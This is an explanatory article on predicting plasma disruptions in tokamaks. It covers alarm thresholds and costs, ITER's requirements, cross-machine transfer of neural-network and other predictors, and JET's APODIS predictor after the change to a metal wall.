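Suppose 1% of 1,000 discharges would disrupt, and a predictor has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it detects 9.5 of the 10 disruptions and gives false alarms in 49.5 of the 990 safe discharges, so about 84% of its alarms are false. If 10% of the discharges would disrupt, the same predictor would average 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 32% of its alarms would be false.

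Whether a predictor is worth using depends on the costs as well as the share of false alarms. With the base-case costs, a predictor that raises five false alarms for every correct one is still worth using. The 9.5 mitigated disruptions cost 19 units, the expected 0.5 missed disruptions cost 25, and the false alarms cost 49.5, for a total of 93.5. Without any alarm, the ten disruptions would cost 500. On the small machine in the table, however, the predictor would raise the total from 50 units to 71.

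### What ITER requires

*Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER*, a 2018 conference paper by Strait, Barr and colleagues, describes how ITER's tolerance for disruptions would shrink as its experiments became more powerful. It draws partly on a scenario that Lehnen and co-workers presented in 2016. ITER has since changed its wall and research plan, so the date of each figure in the table matters.

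| Quantity | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions in early operation at reduced current and energy | More leeway than later | 2018 |
| Unmitigated disruptions above 8.4 million amperes | Possibly only one or two in the machine's lifetime | 2018 |
| Unmitigated disruptions as the current approaches 15 million amperes | About 1 in 10,000 discharges | 2018 |
| All disruptions at full fusion power | 1% of discharges | 2016 scenario |
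| Share of these that mitigation must handle | 95–99% | 2016 scenario |
| Warning for the mitigation trigger | Perhaps as little as 30 milliseconds before the thermal quench | 2018 |
| Disruption budget for the tungsten machine | Still under study | 2025 |

The limits on unmitigated disruptions are consistent with one another only at their strictest values. If 1% of discharges disrupt and mitigation handles 95% of those disruptions, 5 discharges in 10,000 have an unmitigated disruption. To reduce that to 1 in 10,000, mitigation must handle 99%. The predictor's true-positive rate must then exceed 99%, because the mitigation pellets will sometimes fail even after a timely alarm.

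The 2016 scenario sets rates for disruptions and for mitigation, but not for false alarms. It still implies a limit on false alarms if a healthy discharge ended by pellets counts as a disruption, since the plasma loses its heat and current either way. The 5% false-positive rate in the worked example, though acceptable on cost alone, would then be five times ITER's 1% disruption limit.

Whether a 30-millisecond warning is enough depends on the pellet. In Lehnen and colleagues' 2020 design, a pellet travels 6.3 metres after leaving the barrel. A pure hydrogen pellet at 780 metres a second would take 8 milliseconds, while a heavier neon pellet at 190 metres a second would take 33 and arrive too late. The trigger signal, the gas valve and the pellet's acceleration would add further delays.

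An alarm that comes too late for the thermal quench can still help. In *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities*, ITER's list of research needs, Loarte, de Vries and colleagues (2025) call for detection in time for the thermal quench if possible, and otherwise in time to soften the current quench and avoid runaway electrons. The cost of such a late alarm lies between m and M.

Proving that the system meets the requirement would take a long time. If it succeeded in 59 disruptions out of 59, engineers could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 95%. At a disruption rate of 1%, seeing that many disruptions would take about 5,900 discharges. Demonstrating a 99% success rate with the same confidence would take 299 successes without a failure, and nearly 30,000 discharges. ITER will therefore have to rely heavily on evidence from its earlier phases, other tokamaks and component tests.

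ITER's new research plan reduces the damage that early mistakes can do. Becoulet, presenting the plan, gives 2034 for the start of research operation, 2036 for full magnetic energy and 2039 for the start of operation with deuterium and tritium. During the first phase, ITER will have a temporary wall without water cooling. Pitts, Rizzi and colleagues explain in *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline* that this lets the operators gain experience with mitigation without risking the complex cooled panels that will replace the temporary wall. In the cost model, the temporary wall lowers M, but only for damage to the wall, because a disruption at 15 million amperes still exerts large forces on the permanent vessel.

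Before ITER can set a disruption budget, physicists need to find the operating range in which unmitigated disruptions don't melt the wall or exert excessive forces, and runaway beams don't melt the wall. The 2025 list includes all three questions. It places detection schemes that work on more than one tokamak in the second of three categories of importance, and several questions about the pellets in the first.

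### From ITER to a power plant

ITER's limits apply per discharge, but a power plant has to run for most of the year. ITER's high-power discharges should burn for 300 to 500 seconds. At 400 seconds each, 10,000 discharges add up to 46 days of burning plasma. One unmitigated disruption per 10,000 discharges would therefore mean about eight a year in a plant that ran continuously with the same risk per second. A disruption rate of 1% per discharge would mean one disruption, mitigated or not, every 11 hours.

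Disruptions raise the price of electricity by damaging parts and stopping production. Suppose repairs after an unmitigated disruption take 30 days. Four such disruptions a year would idle the plant for about a third of the year. If its annual costs stayed the same, each unit of electricity would cost about 50% more. The effect would be the same with 120 mitigated disruptions a year that each stopped the plant for one day. A plant therefore needs to avoid disruptions, even if it can mitigate nearly all of them.

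These numbers are invented, but published work reaches a similar conclusion. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites an economic analysis by Maris and co-workers, who found that even moderate disruption rates raise the cost of electricity enough to threaten fusion's commercial viability. For comparison, the paper puts the disruption rate on JET at roughly 3–4% of routine discharges. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) says that neutrons will make a plant's internal components brittle. It argues that the feasibility of fusion power depends heavily on keeping disruptions mild and rare enough that operators do not have to replace these components often.

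### How distribution shift affects a threshold

A 2% threshold makes sense only if the predictor's score is a probability. When a calibrated predictor gives a score of 2%, a disruption follows 2% of the time. Engineers can calibrate raw scores by comparing them with the outcomes of past discharges, but the calibration may no longer hold under distribution shift.

One reason is that the risk indicated by a given score may change. For example, after a change of sensors or wall, a score that used to indicate a 2% risk might indicate 10%.

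The other reason is that the base rate, the share of discharges that disrupt, may change. Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues (2020) report in *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* that experience and better control reduced the disruption rate in one family of DIII-D experiments from about 10–15% to below 1–2% between 1997 and 2009. A predictor calibrated on the early discharges would overstate the risk in the later ones, even if disruptive and safe plasmas each looked the same as before.

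In that case, Bayes' theorem gives the correction. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

If the base rate of disruptions falls from 10% to 1%, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. A score of 20%, or odds of 1:4, then means true odds of 1:44, a risk of about 2.2%. To keep acting at a true risk of 2%, the operators would have to raise the score threshold from 2% to about 18%. If they left it at 2%, the alarm would go off at a true risk of about 0.2%.

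The correction is harder in practice because better control prevents some types of disruption more than others. If it prevents most of the slow ones, a larger share of the remaining disruptions will be sudden, and the old scores may miss them. Operators need to observe new disruptions to measure either change, but on an expensive machine they want as few as possible. The two errors can also offset each other. A new sensor that lowers every score could hide the effect of a lower base rate, so the number of alarms would look normal while the predictor missed more disruptions.

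Even a perfectly calibrated predictor needs a new threshold on a new tokamak if the costs differ. In the cost table, moving from the small machine to the base case lowers the threshold from 25% to 2% without any change in the physics.

### One trigger or several responses

Firing the pellets is the most drastic response, and operators can often try something milder first. Strait and colleagues report that existing alarms already use lower thresholds for gentler preventive actions. The cost model can include these actions if each response has its own costs. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, "slow down" means reducing the heating or changing the plasma's shape. It prevents two in five disruptions, while a controlled ramp-down prevents about nine in ten.

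| Response | Cost if the plasma was healthy | Average cost if a disruption was coming | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 50 | below 0.25% |
| Slow down | 0.05 | 30 | 0.25–1.8% |
| Ramp down | 0.5 | 6 | 1.8–11% |
| Fire pellets | 1 | 2 | above 11% |

If pellets are the only response available, the operator should fire them when the risk of disruption exceeds 2%. Adding the milder responses raises that threshold to 11%, so fewer healthy plasmas receive pellets. The operator also starts to act at a much lower risk, because a needless slowdown does so little harm.

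Humphreys and colleagues sketch a sequence like this for the plasma's vertical position, based on the largest displacement the coils can still correct. If a forecast shows, more than 4 seconds ahead, that this margin will become too small, the controller gives less weight to the desired shape. If the margin falls below a warning level, the controller overrides the shape targets and makes the plasma less elongated. At the alarm level, ideally more than 2 seconds before control is lost, it overrides most other goals and prepares for a disruption, with termination as the last step. If the margin recovers, the controller returns to normal operation.

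A sequence like this requires more from a predictor than triggering mitigation does, because the controller has to know which danger is approaching and have time to change the plasma. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* suggests that 50–100 milliseconds of warning would allow a graceful termination, but on ITER that would be too short to lower the 15-million-ampere current gradually and would only leave time to fire pellets.

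Experiments show that early action can prevent a disruption. On ASDEX Upgrade, a tokamak in Garching, Germany, one discharge disrupted after it crossed a density limit. In another, the controller turned off the gas and drove current with microwaves, and the plasma recovered. Strait and colleagues also report stable ramp-downs on present machines at rates equivalent to the fastest planned for ITER. But a ramp-down can itself end in a disruption, as many did during the random forest's live trial on DIII-D. A needless ramp-down could therefore cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, though usually at a lower current.

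The predictor's score may also be a poor guide to how strongly to respond. Boyer and colleagues mapped the disruptivity of plasmas with different currents and stored energies, and found that plasmas with the same score could be at very different distances from the disruption boundary. They recommend controlling that distance, with enough margin that measurement noise does not trigger mitigation. A successful intervention makes it harder to tell whether the alarm was correct, since the plasma might have survived anyway.

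Milder responses cannot always replace the pellets. When a fragment of the wall falls into the plasma, there may be no time for a ramp-down. The controller must then either fire the pellets or do nothing, so the original 2% threshold applies, not 11%. A controller with several responses therefore needs to estimate both how likely a disruption is and how soon it will come.

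## How well does a predictor work on a tokamak it was not trained on?

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on EAST discharges, and it classified 91% of a separate set of EAST discharges correctly. They then ran it on 1,596 J-TEXT discharges. It raised an alarm in 99% of the disruptive discharges but also in 91% of the healthy ones, so it classified only 26% of the total correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right 81% of the time, because 1,300 of the 1,596 discharges were healthy.

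Because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of discharges, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is a better measure. This difference is zero for any program whose alarms are unrelated to the outcome, including one that always or never raises an alarm. For the network, it was 81 percentage points on EAST and 8 on J-TEXT.

### Four remedies for one network

Liu and colleagues tried to close this gap without using any disruptions from J-TEXT. The table follows the network through their remedies.

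| Version of the network | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled EAST discharges | 99% | 91% | 8 points | 26% |
| With self-supervised pre-training | 79% | 56% | 23 points | 50% |
| With simulated J-TEXT signals added | 92% | 73% | 19 points | 39% |
| With the simulated signals adapted | 69% | 45% | 24 points | 57% |
| No network, never an alarm | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 81% |

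Self-supervised pre-training uses data without labels. The network has two branches, one for magnetic fluctuations and one for X-ray emission, current, magnetic field, density and safety factor. Each branch turns a short segment of a discharge into a list of numbers. For a magnetic list q, the training minimises

L = −log [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)],

where k⁺ is the list from the other branch for the same segment, the kᵢ are all the candidates in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when q resembles its true partner more than it resembles the others. The branches therefore have to pick up how magnetic activity and X-ray emission vary together, which is more likely to hold on another tokamak than the quirks of one set of sensors. After 18 million EAST segments, the group froze both branches and trained only the final layers on disruptions.

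Next, the group simulated J-TEXT plasmas with NIMROD, a code that treats the plasma as a conducting fluid in three dimensions. Injected impurities made some plasmas collapse, while others received only a small magnetic disturbance and stayed stable. A second program calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have measured. Training on these signals raised the false-positive rate from 56% to 73%. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the difference between clean simulated signals and real ones.

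Fourier adaptation makes the simulated signals look more like measurements. It splits each one-millisecond stretch into frequencies, replaces the strength of each frequency with its average in real EAST data, and keeps the simulated timing of the waves (their phase). This adds realistic noise but may also remove useful information, because if every stretch gets the same average strengths, a tearing mode no longer appears to grow from one millisecond to the next.

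The last remedy, covariance matching, adjusts the network so that its internal features vary together in the same way for simulated and real discharges. The paper gives no separate result for this step. It also describes the real discharges as coming from the target device, which would mean that the method used unlabeled J-TEXT measurements. The result may therefore not be strictly zero-shot, since ITER would have no such measurements before its first plasma.

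Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The simulated signals and both forms of adaptation together raised the difference between the two rates by only one point, from 23 to 24. Accuracy rose by seven points, but mainly because the final network raised fewer alarms on a test set with few disruptions. Ignoring one in eight of the pre-trained network's alarms at random would have raised its accuracy from 50% to about 54%. The final network's alarms carried little information, because 26% of discharges with an alarm disrupted, compared with 19% of all the J-TEXT discharges.

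### The first transfers between machines

Researchers have known for two decades that predictors work less well on a tokamak they were not trained on. Windsor et al. published a neural-network predictor for JET and ASDEX Upgrade in 2005. *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression* (Ferreira, 2023) describes one of the earliest attempts to train a predictor on one machine and test it on another. That model was 90% accurate on the first machine and at most 70% accurate on the second.

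Most later studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which measures how well a predictor ranks disruptive discharges above healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every alarm threshold. The AUC is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for guesswork.

The AUC does not measure how hard it is to choose an alarm threshold for a new machine. If a more sensitive sensor raises every score by 0.3, the ranking of the discharges and the AUC stay the same, but an alarm set at 0.5 now goes off in plasmas that used to score 0.2. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing how discharges on the new machine end. Some of the false alarms on J-TEXT may have come from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad ranking, but Liu and colleagues report no AUC that would show whether they did.

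In 2019, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang reported what they believed was the first substantial transfer of a learned predictor between tokamaks, in *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*. Their fusion recurrent neural network (FRNN) produces a score every millisecond. Convolutional layers slide small filters along the temperature and density profiles, from the centre of the plasma to its edge, and reduce each profile to a few numbers that describe its shape. The network joins these numbers to single-valued signals such as the current and the radiated power. A recurrent layer combines them with an internal state carried over from the previous millisecond, so a rise in radiation that takes a second can still affect the score. A final layer computes the score from the recurrent layer's output.

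They compared FRNN with several conventional methods, of which gradient-boosted trees did best. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the AUCs when alarms must come at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption.

| Training data | Tested on | Boosted trees | FRNN without profiles | FRNN with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
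| JET | DIII-D | 0.636 | 0.761 | – |
| DIII-D | JET | 0.616 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| DIII-D and 21 JET discharges | JET | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.911 |

The recurrent network was clearly better in the first two rows, which are zero-shot. Transfer also worked better from the smaller machine to the larger one, the direction required for ITER, although a single pair of tokamaks is weak evidence for a general rule. Liu and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from a larger machine to a smaller one with much shorter precursors.

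For the last row, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues added 5 disruptive and 16 healthy discharges from JET itself to the training data. This improved the boosted trees' score by 0.235, slightly more than the 0.220 gained by replacing the trees with the full recurrent network. The benefit levelled off after about seven disruptive discharges.

### Borrowed disruptions and local healthy discharges

Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, asked which kind of data transfers between tokamaks. Their hybrid network takes in 12 signals over ten time steps. Convolutional layers with windows of one to six steps pick out short-term changes, and recurrent layers link changes further apart. Each step lasts 5 milliseconds on C-Mod, 10 on DIII-D and 25 on EAST, which partly compensates for the machines' different speeds.

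The network reached an AUC of 0.801 on C-Mod, 0.947 on DIII-D and 0.973 on EAST, with 50 milliseconds of warning, when it was trained and tested on one machine at a time. The group then treated EAST as a new machine. They trained the network on more than a thousand discharges from C-Mod and DIII-D, plus thousands of healthy discharges and only 20 disruptive ones from EAST. The AUC was 0.959, close to the result with all the EAST data. Including disruptions from the other machines also improved the predictions when C-Mod or DIII-D was treated as the new machine.

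Zhu and colleagues concluded that healthy discharges are specific to each machine, while disruptive ones contain knowledge that applies to other machines. That would suit a new tokamak, which could collect its own healthy discharges without damage and take disruptive examples from elsewhere. But it would need thousands of healthy discharges first, so the result is little guide to how well a predictor would work in the machine's first months. The few disruptions from EAST may also matter out of proportion to their number. If every disruptive example came from other machines and every healthy one from EAST, a network could do well in training just by recognising which machine each discharge came from.

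Later work on C-Mod shows that a predictor's performance depends heavily on the target machine. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (Chayapathy, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used DisruptionBench, a standard set of tests built from about 30,000 discharges on the same three tokamaks. It tested three kinds of network with C-Mod as the new machine, each with and without artificially altered copies of the training data. Without any C-Mod discharges in training, the networks had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.61, barely better than guessing. The AUCs were 0.54 to 0.73 with a few C-Mod discharges, and 0.71 to 0.85 with all the data from the three machines.

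Altering the training data had no consistent effect in the zero-shot case. The learned alterations that Chayapathy and colleagues proposed raised the AUC of two networks by about 0.03 to 0.04 and lowered the third's by 0.05. Each result came from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. Predictors trained on C-Mod's own data scored 0.68 to 0.81 in the same tests, so poor transfer explains only part of the low scores.

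### What dimensionless inputs equalise

One way to make tokamaks comparable is to express measurements relative to a physical limit. The Greenwald fraction does this for density:

f = nπa² / I,

with the average density n in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, the minor radius a in metres and the current I in millions of amperes. At a density of 0.5 and the typical currents of the two machines, f is about 0.49 on J-TEXT and 0.71 on EAST. The same density is therefore much closer to the limit on EAST, and a predictor that takes in f instead of n has this information from the start.

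The edge safety factor, q = 2πa²B / (μ₀RI), works in a similar way, but only for a round plasma such as J-TEXT's. EAST's plasma is taller than it is wide, and typical values give q = 1.8, which is below the danger level of 2 even when the plasma is healthy. A common correction multiplies q by (1 + κ²)/2, where κ is the plasma's height divided by its width. With κ = 1.6, EAST's q becomes about 3.2. Liu and colleagues give the round-plasma formula for both machines, so the same q in their inputs may not correspond to the same distance from the limit on each machine.

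Normalising each machine's data with its own average and standard deviation, as many groups do, can undo some of the benefit of using inputs that are comparable across machines. If the Greenwald fraction averages 0.3 on one tokamak and 0.6 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both, a fraction of 0.7 becomes 4 on the first and 1 on the second, although both plasmas are equally close to the density limit.

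Even so, simple scaling has worked better in practice. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues considered dimensionless combinations, but got the best results by dividing each signal by its typical variation. Zhu and colleagues did best when they normalised each machine separately, and doubted that anyone could find a common physical scale that would extend to ITER. However, a machine that has not yet run has no averages to use for this. For J-TEXT, Liu and colleagues took the averages from the simulated signals.

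Using dimensionless quantities also doesn't remove differences between the machines' sensors. In *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compare J-TEXT and EAST. They count the cycles a magnetic disturbance makes around the ring by dividing the phase difference between two probes by the angle between them. The probes are 22.5 degrees apart on J-TEXT and 45 degrees apart on EAST, so a disturbance with one cycle produces the same 45-degree phase difference on EAST as a disturbance with two cycles produces on J-TEXT. A network that works from the raw signals could confuse the two.

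Shen and colleagues avoid this by calculating 25 physical features separately for each machine, from 90 sensor channels on J-TEXT and 65 on EAST. They filter the magnetic signals at 50 kilohertz on J-TEXT and 10 kilohertz on EAST. For the arrays that view the plasma along many lines, they use the variance, the skewness (asymmetry) and the kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are), which can be calculated for any number of channels. One J-TEXT feature had no equivalent on EAST because its calculation assumed a round plasma.

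Even when two tokamaks have equivalent measurements, their plasmas can change at different speeds and disrupt for different reasons. Current takes about 25 milliseconds to spread through a J-TEXT plasma and more than 500 on EAST. Before a disruption, J-TEXT plasmas usually shift towards the outside of the ring and EAST plasmas towards the inside, perhaps because the control systems differ. A predictor trained on J-TEXT to treat an outward shift as dangerous will therefore give the wrong weight to plasma position on EAST. On C-Mod, Zhu and colleagues found that about 40% of the disruptive sequences looked like healthy ones, mainly because molybdenum from the wall made the plasma radiate its heat away within a few tens of milliseconds. Training on disruptions from a carbon-walled machine would prepare a predictor poorly for these.

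### Adapting a predictor with a few discharges

If the new machine has produced a few discharges, engineers can adjust an existing network instead of training one from scratch. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2022) did this in *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor*, using a network trained on 494 J-TEXT discharges. Its first layers extract features from each type of instrument separately, with a time window suited to the physics. For example, the window for a tearing mode that rotates about 3,000 times a second is 2 milliseconds, or about six cycles. Later layers track how these features change over time, and a classifier produces the disruption score.

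The method, parameter-based transfer, reuses the network's trained weights. The team froze the first layers, on the assumption that they detect patterns common to all tokamaks, and gently retrained the rest on 10 disruptive and 10 healthy EAST discharges. They tested the retrained network on 360 discharges from later EAST campaigns, half of them disruptive. Its ROC curve was almost as good as that of a network trained on 1,896 EAST discharges.

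Of the alternatives tested, the J-TEXT network without any EAST data did worst, behind even a network trained from scratch on the 20 EAST discharges. Mixing those 20 with the J-TEXT data hardly helped, because the J-TEXT discharges far outnumbered them. Replacing the classifier with a new one worked less well than adjusting the old one, so some of what the classifier had learned on J-TEXT was useful on EAST. Zheng and colleagues present these comparisons as curves, without error rates at a chosen threshold.

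Domain adaptation, used by Shen and colleagues, changes the training data so that they resemble data from the new machine. Their version starts from CORAL (correlation alignment), a standard technique. Let C_S be the covariance matrix of the J-TEXT features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together, and let C_T be the same matrix for EAST. CORAL replaces each J-TEXT feature vector x with

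x′ = x C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2).

The first matrix removes the correlations found on J-TEXT, and the second adds those found on EAST. With a single feature, this multiplies x by the ratio of the standard deviations, so if the feature varies three times as much on EAST, every J-TEXT value triples. The supervised version does this separately for disruptive and healthy data.

The results on 360 test discharges, with 10 disruptive and 100 healthy EAST discharges, are below. An alarm counted only if it came at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption.

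| Method | AUC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-TEXT predictor used directly | 0.642 | – | – |
| J-TEXT and EAST data mixed | 0.764 | 73% | 28% |
| CORAL without labels | 0.797 | 91% | 47% |
| CORAL with labels | 0.890 | 90% | 26% |
| Trained on 1,896 EAST discharges | 0.936 | 93% | 16% |

Labels clearly helped, but these error rates are probably optimistic. The team chose each threshold so that the predictor would catch at least 90% of the EAST disruptions where possible, which requires knowing how the discharges ended. The thresholds were 0.01 for the mixed data, 0.31 for CORAL without labels, 0.58 for CORAL with labels and 0.93 for the predictor trained on EAST. An operator who used one predictor's threshold with another could get very different error rates.

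The method also has to estimate the covariance matrix of the disruptive data, which contains 325 different numbers for 25 features, from only ten discharges, whose neighbouring time slices are nearly identical. Matching covariances cannot correct the opposite shifts of the plasma either, because a displacement has the same variance whether it is inward or outward. All the transferred predictors handled the features related to these shifts differently from the predictor trained on EAST.

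Shen and colleagues' feature distributions seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues' conclusion about healthy data, but Zhu and colleagues tested which data improved predictions, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. Shen and colleagues found that, after normalisation, healthy data from J-TEXT and EAST had similar distributions for 14 of the 25 features, and disruptive data for only 9. Some of this agreement is automatic, because normalisation gives every feature the same average and spread, and most of the data are healthy. Features can also match individually and still combine differently.

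Training data from another tokamak can also make a predictor worse. Zheng, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption Prediction for Future Tokamak Reactors from Different Perspectives*, trained networks on either 2 or 20 EAST discharges, half of them disruptive, with or without 1,021 discharges from J-TEXT. They also penalised some networks for predictions that conflicted with known physical limits. The paper does not name the measure behind its scores, but higher is better. With two EAST discharges, the best score was 0.836, from a network with the physical penalty and no J-TEXT data. Adding the J-TEXT data lowered it to 0.803. With 20 EAST discharges, adding the J-TEXT data raised the best score from 0.905 to 0.948. Two discharges were apparently too few for the network to learn how the machines differ.

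### Anomaly detectors for the first discharge

An anomaly detector needs no disruptions in its training data. It learns what healthy plasmas look like and raises an alarm when the measurements no longer fit. One common type, the autoencoder, is a neural network trained to compress its inputs into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them from that list. If it is trained only on healthy discharges, it should reconstruct healthy plasmas well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Several detectors of this kind reached true-positive rates of about 90% and false-positive rates below 10% when Zheng and colleagues trained and tested them on the same machine, either J-TEXT or EAST.

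For a new machine, the team modified the autoencoder so that it can also learn from disruptions when some become available. Let E be the reconstruction error of a sample and y its label, 1 for healthy and 0 for the run-up to a disruption. Training minimises the average of

yE + αβ(1 − y)/E.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of healthy samples, and the second rewards poor reconstruction of disruptive ones. The constant α weights the disruptive samples. β is the number of healthy samples divided by the number of disruptive ones, which keeps the more numerous healthy samples from dominating. When there are no disruptive samples, β is zero and the second term vanishes, so the same program can run before and after the first disruption.

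Zheng and colleagues trained this detector on J-TEXT and ran it on EAST from the first discharge in the data. As EAST discharges accumulated, they retrained it regularly and adjusted the threshold to the recent reconstruction errors. Allowing 20 milliseconds for the response, the detector caught 86% of the disruptions, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. These figures cover the whole sequence, including the period after it had been trained on many EAST discharges. Zheng and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate at the start of operation as higher than acceptable.

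The detector raises false alarms because it flags unusual plasmas, which may be safe. Operators of a new tokamak raise the current, density and heating step by step, and each step produces plasmas that the detector has not learned to reconstruct. A more tolerant threshold would reduce the false alarms but could miss disruptions that begin with small changes. Retraining helps only if the new labels are right, and when an alarm has ended a discharge, it is uncertain whether the plasma would have disrupted.

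### How the studies compare

The next table orders the main results by how much experimental data from the new machine each study used. Dashes mark missing figures, because several studies report only an AUC or a curve.

| Study | From → to | Data from the new machine | Test set | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | EAST → J-TEXT | Zero-shot, with simulated signals; possibly unlabelled measurements | 296 disruptive, 1,300 healthy | 69% | 45% | – |
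| Chayapathy and colleagues | DIII-D, EAST → C-Mod | Zero-shot | C-Mod discharges | – | – | 0.52–0.61 |
| Shen and colleagues | J-TEXT → EAST | Zero-shot, apart from normalisation | 180 disruptive, 180 healthy | – | – | 0.642 |
| Kates-Harbeck and colleagues | DIII-D → JET | Zero-shot | JET discharges | – | – | 0.836 |
| Zheng and colleagues (2022) | J-TEXT → EAST | 10 disruptive, 10 healthy | 180 disruptive, 180 healthy | – | – | – |
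| Ferreira | HL-2A, J-TEXT → C-Mod | 20 discharges | C-Mod, whole discharges | 96% | 2.5% | 0.980 |
| Kates-Harbeck and colleagues | DIII-D → JET | 5 disruptive, 16 healthy | Remaining JET discharges | – | – | 0.911 |
| Shen and colleagues | J-TEXT → EAST | 10 disruptive, 100 healthy | 180 disruptive, 180 healthy | 90% | 26% | 0.890 |
| Zhu and colleagues | C-Mod, DIII-D → EAST | 20 disruptive, thousands healthy | 1,674 EAST discharges | – | – | 0.959 |
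| Zheng and colleagues (2025) | J-TEXT → EAST | None at first, then earlier discharges | EAST discharges in sequence | 86% | 6% | – |

The best figures in the table come from a different task, a 2023 competition to classify C-Mod discharges, which Ferreira won. The training data included 20 C-Mod discharges and larger sets from J-TEXT and HL-2A, another Chinese tokamak. The winning method calculated more than 700 statistics from each complete signal and used the other two machines mainly to choose which signals to rely on. Disruptive discharges tend to be shorter, so for some signals the most informative statistic was the length of the recording, which a live alarm cannot use.

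Shen and colleagues' zero-shot test probably used some information from the new machine, EAST, because they calculated the normalisation for EAST from the 110 EAST discharges in their small training set.

Shen's *Predicting disruption in future tokamaks with fewer data by more physics-guided*, a summary slide from a 2023 workshop, reports a more encouraging zero-shot result on EAST, with an AUC of about 0.9, a true-positive rate of about 90% and a false-positive rate of about 30%. Shen attributes this to normalised inputs and better data. Shen, Zheng and colleagues' abstract (2023) for the same workshop explains that image and language models receive pixels or word fragments in a standard form, while disruption predictors have no standard input. If the result holds up, careful data preparation may matter as much as the choice of adaptation method. But the slide does not describe the test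 set, and the later zero-shot results on C-Mod and J-TEXT were much worse.

Even a false-positive rate of 30% would be far too high for ITER. If 1% of discharges would disrupt, the predictor would raise about 33 false alarms for every correct one. The studies that used discharges from the new machine did better, but most needed at least five disruptions there. Tests on archived data do not measure the damage those disruptions would do.

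EAST and J-TEXT are also imperfect substitutes for a new machine, because researchers already had years of data from both when they chose the signals, time windows and adaptation methods, and could see which choices worked. In a stricter test, they would fix the predictor and its alarm threshold before the new tokamak's first discharge and count every alarm from then on.

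## What happens when the same tokamak changes, and can the predictor notice?

JET came close to such a test in 2011. Its operators had just replaced the carbon tiles facing the plasma with a wall of beryllium and tungsten, the materials then planned for ITER. *Results of the JET Real-Time Disruption Predictor in the ITER-Like Wall Campaigns* (Vega, Dormido-Canto and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of a disruption predictor trained only on carbon-wall discharges. The trial ran during the first campaigns with the new wall, from August 2011 to July 2012. The control system recorded the predictor's alarms without acting on them, so they could not affect how a discharge ended.

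### How APODIS works

The predictor, APODIS (Advanced Predictor of Disruptions), uses seven signals: the plasma current, locked-mode signal, density, radiated power, heating power, rate of change of stored energy, and internal inductance, which measures how strongly the current concentrates near the plasma's centre. Every 32 milliseconds while the current is above 750,000 amperes, APODIS calculates each signal's average and a measure of its fluctuations.

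These 14 numbers go into a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes so that the margin on either side is as wide as possible. Its output is

D(x) = K + Σ αᵢ exp(−|vᵢ − x|²),

where x is the list of 14 numbers, the vᵢ are the training examples nearest the boundary, the αᵢ are their weights and K is a constant. Disruptive and healthy examples have weights of opposite sign, so the sign of D depends mainly on which kind x resembles more. Three of these classifiers judge the three most recent windows, and a fourth combines their outputs into a decision. To find good settings, Vega and colleagues trained 7,500 versions, each on 125 disruptive and 100 healthy discharges.

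### APODIS before and after the change of wall

The table shows results for the carbon-trained APODIS. The 2013–14 figures come from Murari (2015), *Overview of disruption prediction at JET during the ILW experimental campaigns*.

| Discharges | Disruptions detected | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon wall, later campaigns than the training data | 213 of 228 (93.4%) | 183 of 3,578 (5.1%) | 156 ms |
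| Metal wall, 2011–12 | 300 of 305 (98.4%) | 6 of 651 (0.9%) | 426 ms |
| Metal wall, 2013–14 | 333 of 390 (85.4%) | 26 of 1,059 (2.5%) | 262 ms, excluding very late and very early alarms |

In the first year, APODIS did better on the new wall than on the old one. Four of its six false alarms came during minor disruptions from which the plasma recovered. A faulty density signal caused another, and the last came as the current passed the level at which APODIS switches on. It missed five disruptions because they developed too quickly for its 32-millisecond windows. A version that updated every millisecond detected all five when the team ran it on the recordings. But *Robustness and Increased Time Resolution of JET Advanced Predictor of Disruptions (APODIS)* (Moreno, Vega and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger offline test in which faster updates also roughly doubled the false-alarm rate, from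 2.9% to 6%.

A new wall can change the risk that a given set of readings implies. APODIS may have held up anyway because it relies most on the locked-mode signal, which a new wall would probably affect less directly than the radiated power. When Moreno and colleagues replaced the locked-mode signal with random noise, APODIS detected no disruptions. Noise in the radiated power left its detection rate unchanged.

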